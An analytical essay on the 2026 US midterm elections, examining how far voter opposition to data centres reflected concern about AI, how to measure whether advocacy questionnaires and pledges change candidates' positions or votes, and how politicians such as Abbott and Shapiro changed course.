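### What voters said on election day

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23 percent of voters in NBC News's exit poll said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56 percent. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) gives the same total but describes the factor as "data centers and AI". The difference matters because a voter worried about losing her job to AI could say yes only to the second version.

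CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. This may not be separate confirmation, because the two networks may have been reporting the same interviews. The polling firm SSRS interviewed tens of thousands of voters for several news organisations at once (NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026)).

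AI mattered to many voters, but most of them cared more about other issues. A voter can call several issues major, and a pollster who names data centres reminds people of them. When voters in the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people had to choose the top issue facing the country, most chose the economy or the state of democracy (AP (2026)). CBS News (2026) attributed the Democrats' victory to economic frustration and disapproval of President Trump.

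CBS News also reports that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed having a data centre in their community. Most Republicans opposed one too but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so millions of people evidently held a strong view on the subject without changing which party they voted for.

TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) argues that the issue changed some votes. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, it found that 65 percent opposed data centres in their communities, and that opponents were more likely to support Democratic candidates even after controlling for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. That is suggestive, but people also pick up opinions from politicians they already like. Someone who had decided in June to vote for a Democrat could have become hostile to data centres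 in August because the candidate kept attacking them.

### Why AI rose on the agenda

Brookings gives a reason to think that the argument about data centres was partly about AI. People can do little to stop a company from releasing a model, but they can fight a data centre because it needs local permits. On this view, a candidate who attacks data centres is also responding to fears about jobs and the loss of human control.

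In the August survey, when opponents of data centres explained their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Another 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and one of them wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a large scale. The last figure probably understates the fear of AI, since people who are asked about a building will naturally talk about noise and water. Still, most of these opponents don't seem worried about AI catastrophes.

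Advocates have an obvious reason to blur data centres and AI safety. Brad Carson of Public First told Miller and colleagues that AI safety's resonance with voters would be a litmus test in 2028. He also took Senator Darline Graham's defeat in South Carolina to show that "being pro-data center can't help you". He may be right about data centres, but her defeat is poor evidence about safety testing. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, ran on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, among other technology issues.

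Public First Action's questionnaire probably didn't cause the data centre backlash, because data centres weren't among its six announced topics. More than 15 candidates signed the AI Pact, a pledge that did cover data centres, but that is very few compared with Absecon's 700.

The timing of the advertisements does little to separate the causes. NPR counted a handful of mentions of data centres in advertisements in January, 62 in June, more than 110 in July and about 164 in August, but campaigns run more advertisements on almost everything as an election approaches. Data centres' share of political advertising would be better evidence. Pew found that data centre advertisements made up about 14 percent of political spending on Facebook and Instagram aimed at Wisconsin between July and October, the highest share of any state, but it did not publish an equivalent figure for the winter.

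Interest in the most advanced models seems to have come instead from a series of cyber incidents. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that after these incidents, concern grew that developers could lose control of their systems, and that lawmakers in both parties were floating proposals about two months before the election. Anyone who read the news that summer had a reason to ask about AI safety, even without a questionnaire. Warnings from researchers probably contributed too, as they did in McMorrow's case, but she heard them in meetings, and it is unclear how much public warnings added.

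A group could measure its questionnaire's effect by sending it to the candidates in a randomly chosen half of House races and later checking every candidate's website. Suppose 20 percent of campaigns would mention testing or audits anyway, and the questionnaire raised this to 30 percent. The group would need roughly 300 campaigns in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more because rivals in the same race copy each other. With two main candidates in most of the 435 districts, there are nearly 870 campaigns, which is enough. The data centre backlash and the hacking incidents would affect both halves equally, so they could not explain a difference between them. The group would have to withhold the questionnaire from half the races for one election, which would be hard for people who believe the matter is urgent.

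### Whether a promise changes a vote in Congress

People who already support a law are more likely to promise to vote for it. Members who made the promise will therefore probably vote for the law more often than members who refused, even if the promise didn't change anyone's vote.

In an example with invented numbers, a group asks 200 of 400 House members, chosen at random, to sign a pledge to vote for mandatory testing, and 100 sign. The other 200 never hear of the pledge, but because the group chose at random, about 100 of them would have signed if asked.

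| Members voting for the testing bill | Asked to sign | Never asked |
|---|---|---|
| Those who signed, or would have | 80 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Those who didn't sign, or wouldn't have | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| All | 110 of 200, or 55% | 105 of 200, or 52.5% |

Among the members the group asked, 80 percent of signers and 30 percent of non-signers voted yes. If the group looks only at these members, it may tell its donors that the pledge raised support by 50 percentage points. The pledge actually changed five votes. In a real Congress, nobody would know which of the unasked members would have signed, so the group could only compare the totals in the bottom row. Those totals differ by 2.5 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

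A group can use pledges to find allies even if signing changes no one's position, as long as the signers mean what they sign. Those allies can matter even if there are few of them, since five votes can be enough to pass a bill. Whether signing changes behavior matters most when the group decides how to spend its money. If signing mostly reveals who already agrees, the group should focus on getting those people elected. If signing makes people keep to a position under pressure, the group should collect as many signatures as it can, including from doubters.

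Most of the candidates the safety network helped in 2026 already agreed with it. Valerie Foushee helps lead an AI commission that House Democrats announced three months before her primary, so any work she now does on AI bills will continue a job she already had. Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California had both written state AI legislation. Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign, according to Miller and colleagues, so he has some claim to a mandate on the subject. But as with Tom Kean's letters, later activity in Congress would be weak evidence of the effect of a group's support.

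A candidate whose stated position conflicts with that of his backers would make a better test. Ben McAdams of Utah campaigned on "federal guardrails" with the support of Leading the Future, which wants only light ones. A bill that overrode state laws and required almost nothing of developers would force him to choose between his stated position and his backer's. A vote against it would be good evidence that he meant what he said, but a vote in favour would be harder to interpret, because he could argue that even weak federal rules are guardrails.

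### Politicians who changed course on data centres

The politicians who most clearly changed their conduct in 2026 had previously promoted AI development. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew in 2026, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and Nazzaro and Frazin report that this finding led Texas to shut down its automatic permit system.

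Selection can't explain this, since Abbott had promoted data centres and was not a secret opponent. He presumably changed his position because he feared losing votes. His announcement also didn't fully change what the state did until an outside group checked. A safety group that collects candidates' answers and never revisits them after the election would miss the equivalent of those permits.

Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, declared in 2025 that his state was "all in on AI". By August 2026 he had signed an executive order with new rules for authorising data centres, after his Republican opponent criticised him as too friendly to technology companies. He then campaigned on the order. By early October, more than half of his campaign committee's advertising money for the year had gone on advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to Marketing Brew. Senator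 Jon Husted of Ohio championed data centres as lieutenant governor, and later introduced a bill in Congress to protect customers from the higher electricity prices that data centres can cause.

A senator who introduces a bill commits to much less than a governor who stops permits or signs an order, because most bills never get a vote. Husted and Abbott both changed position late and still lost, Husted to Sherrod Brown and Abbott to Gina Hinojosa, who told voters that Abbott's pause existed "in name only".

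These cases show that American politicians will act against their earlier views on AI within a year or so. But the pressure came from opponents and an angry public. In the NBC poll, three-quarters of voters opposed a data centre in their own community. No interest group's questionnaire puts that much pressure on candidates, because one who ignores ten questions about model testing risks only criticism on a website.

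### Plans for the new Congress

Members elected in November take their seats in January 2027, so the newcomers have no voting record in Congress yet. Some returning Democrats have said what they want to do with their majority. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said protecting Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" must be a top priority. Senator Ed Markey told Miller and colleagues that technology chiefs would "need to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing".

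Subpoenas would be a real change because a company can ignore a letter like the one Tom Kean sent in 2024, but a committee with a subpoena can legally compel it to hand over documents, including the results of safety tests. It's unclear whether committees will ask for those results. Casar and Markey were talking about the industry's wealth and power, and a chairman who wants to embarrass a billionaire may find campaign donations or electricity contracts more useful than a report on biological weapons.

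Towns and states approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures restricting data centres or related facilities, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited the results in calling for a national ban. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) objects that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Cato, a free-market think tank, prefers to let each community decide.

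People who want to slow down the most advanced AI may welcome a ban on data centres anyway, because training new models takes enormous computing power. Brookings expects that more moratoriums would slow AI's growth. But companies can build elsewhere, and Cato points out that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. A ban also wouldn't require anyone to test a model, nor would it protect an employee who reports a danger. Congress could spend two years fighting about data centres and pass nothing that the safety groups had asked candidates about.

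How politicians act on AI will depend largely on why they think their colleagues lost, which may not be the real reason. In a memo written before the election, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". It warned that if he lost and data centres got the blame, politicians across the country "will not go near the next one". Husted did lose, but voters that year were also unhappy about prices and the president, and his party did badly almost everywhere. Senators will still avoid data centres in 2028 if they believe the memo, whether or not it was right.
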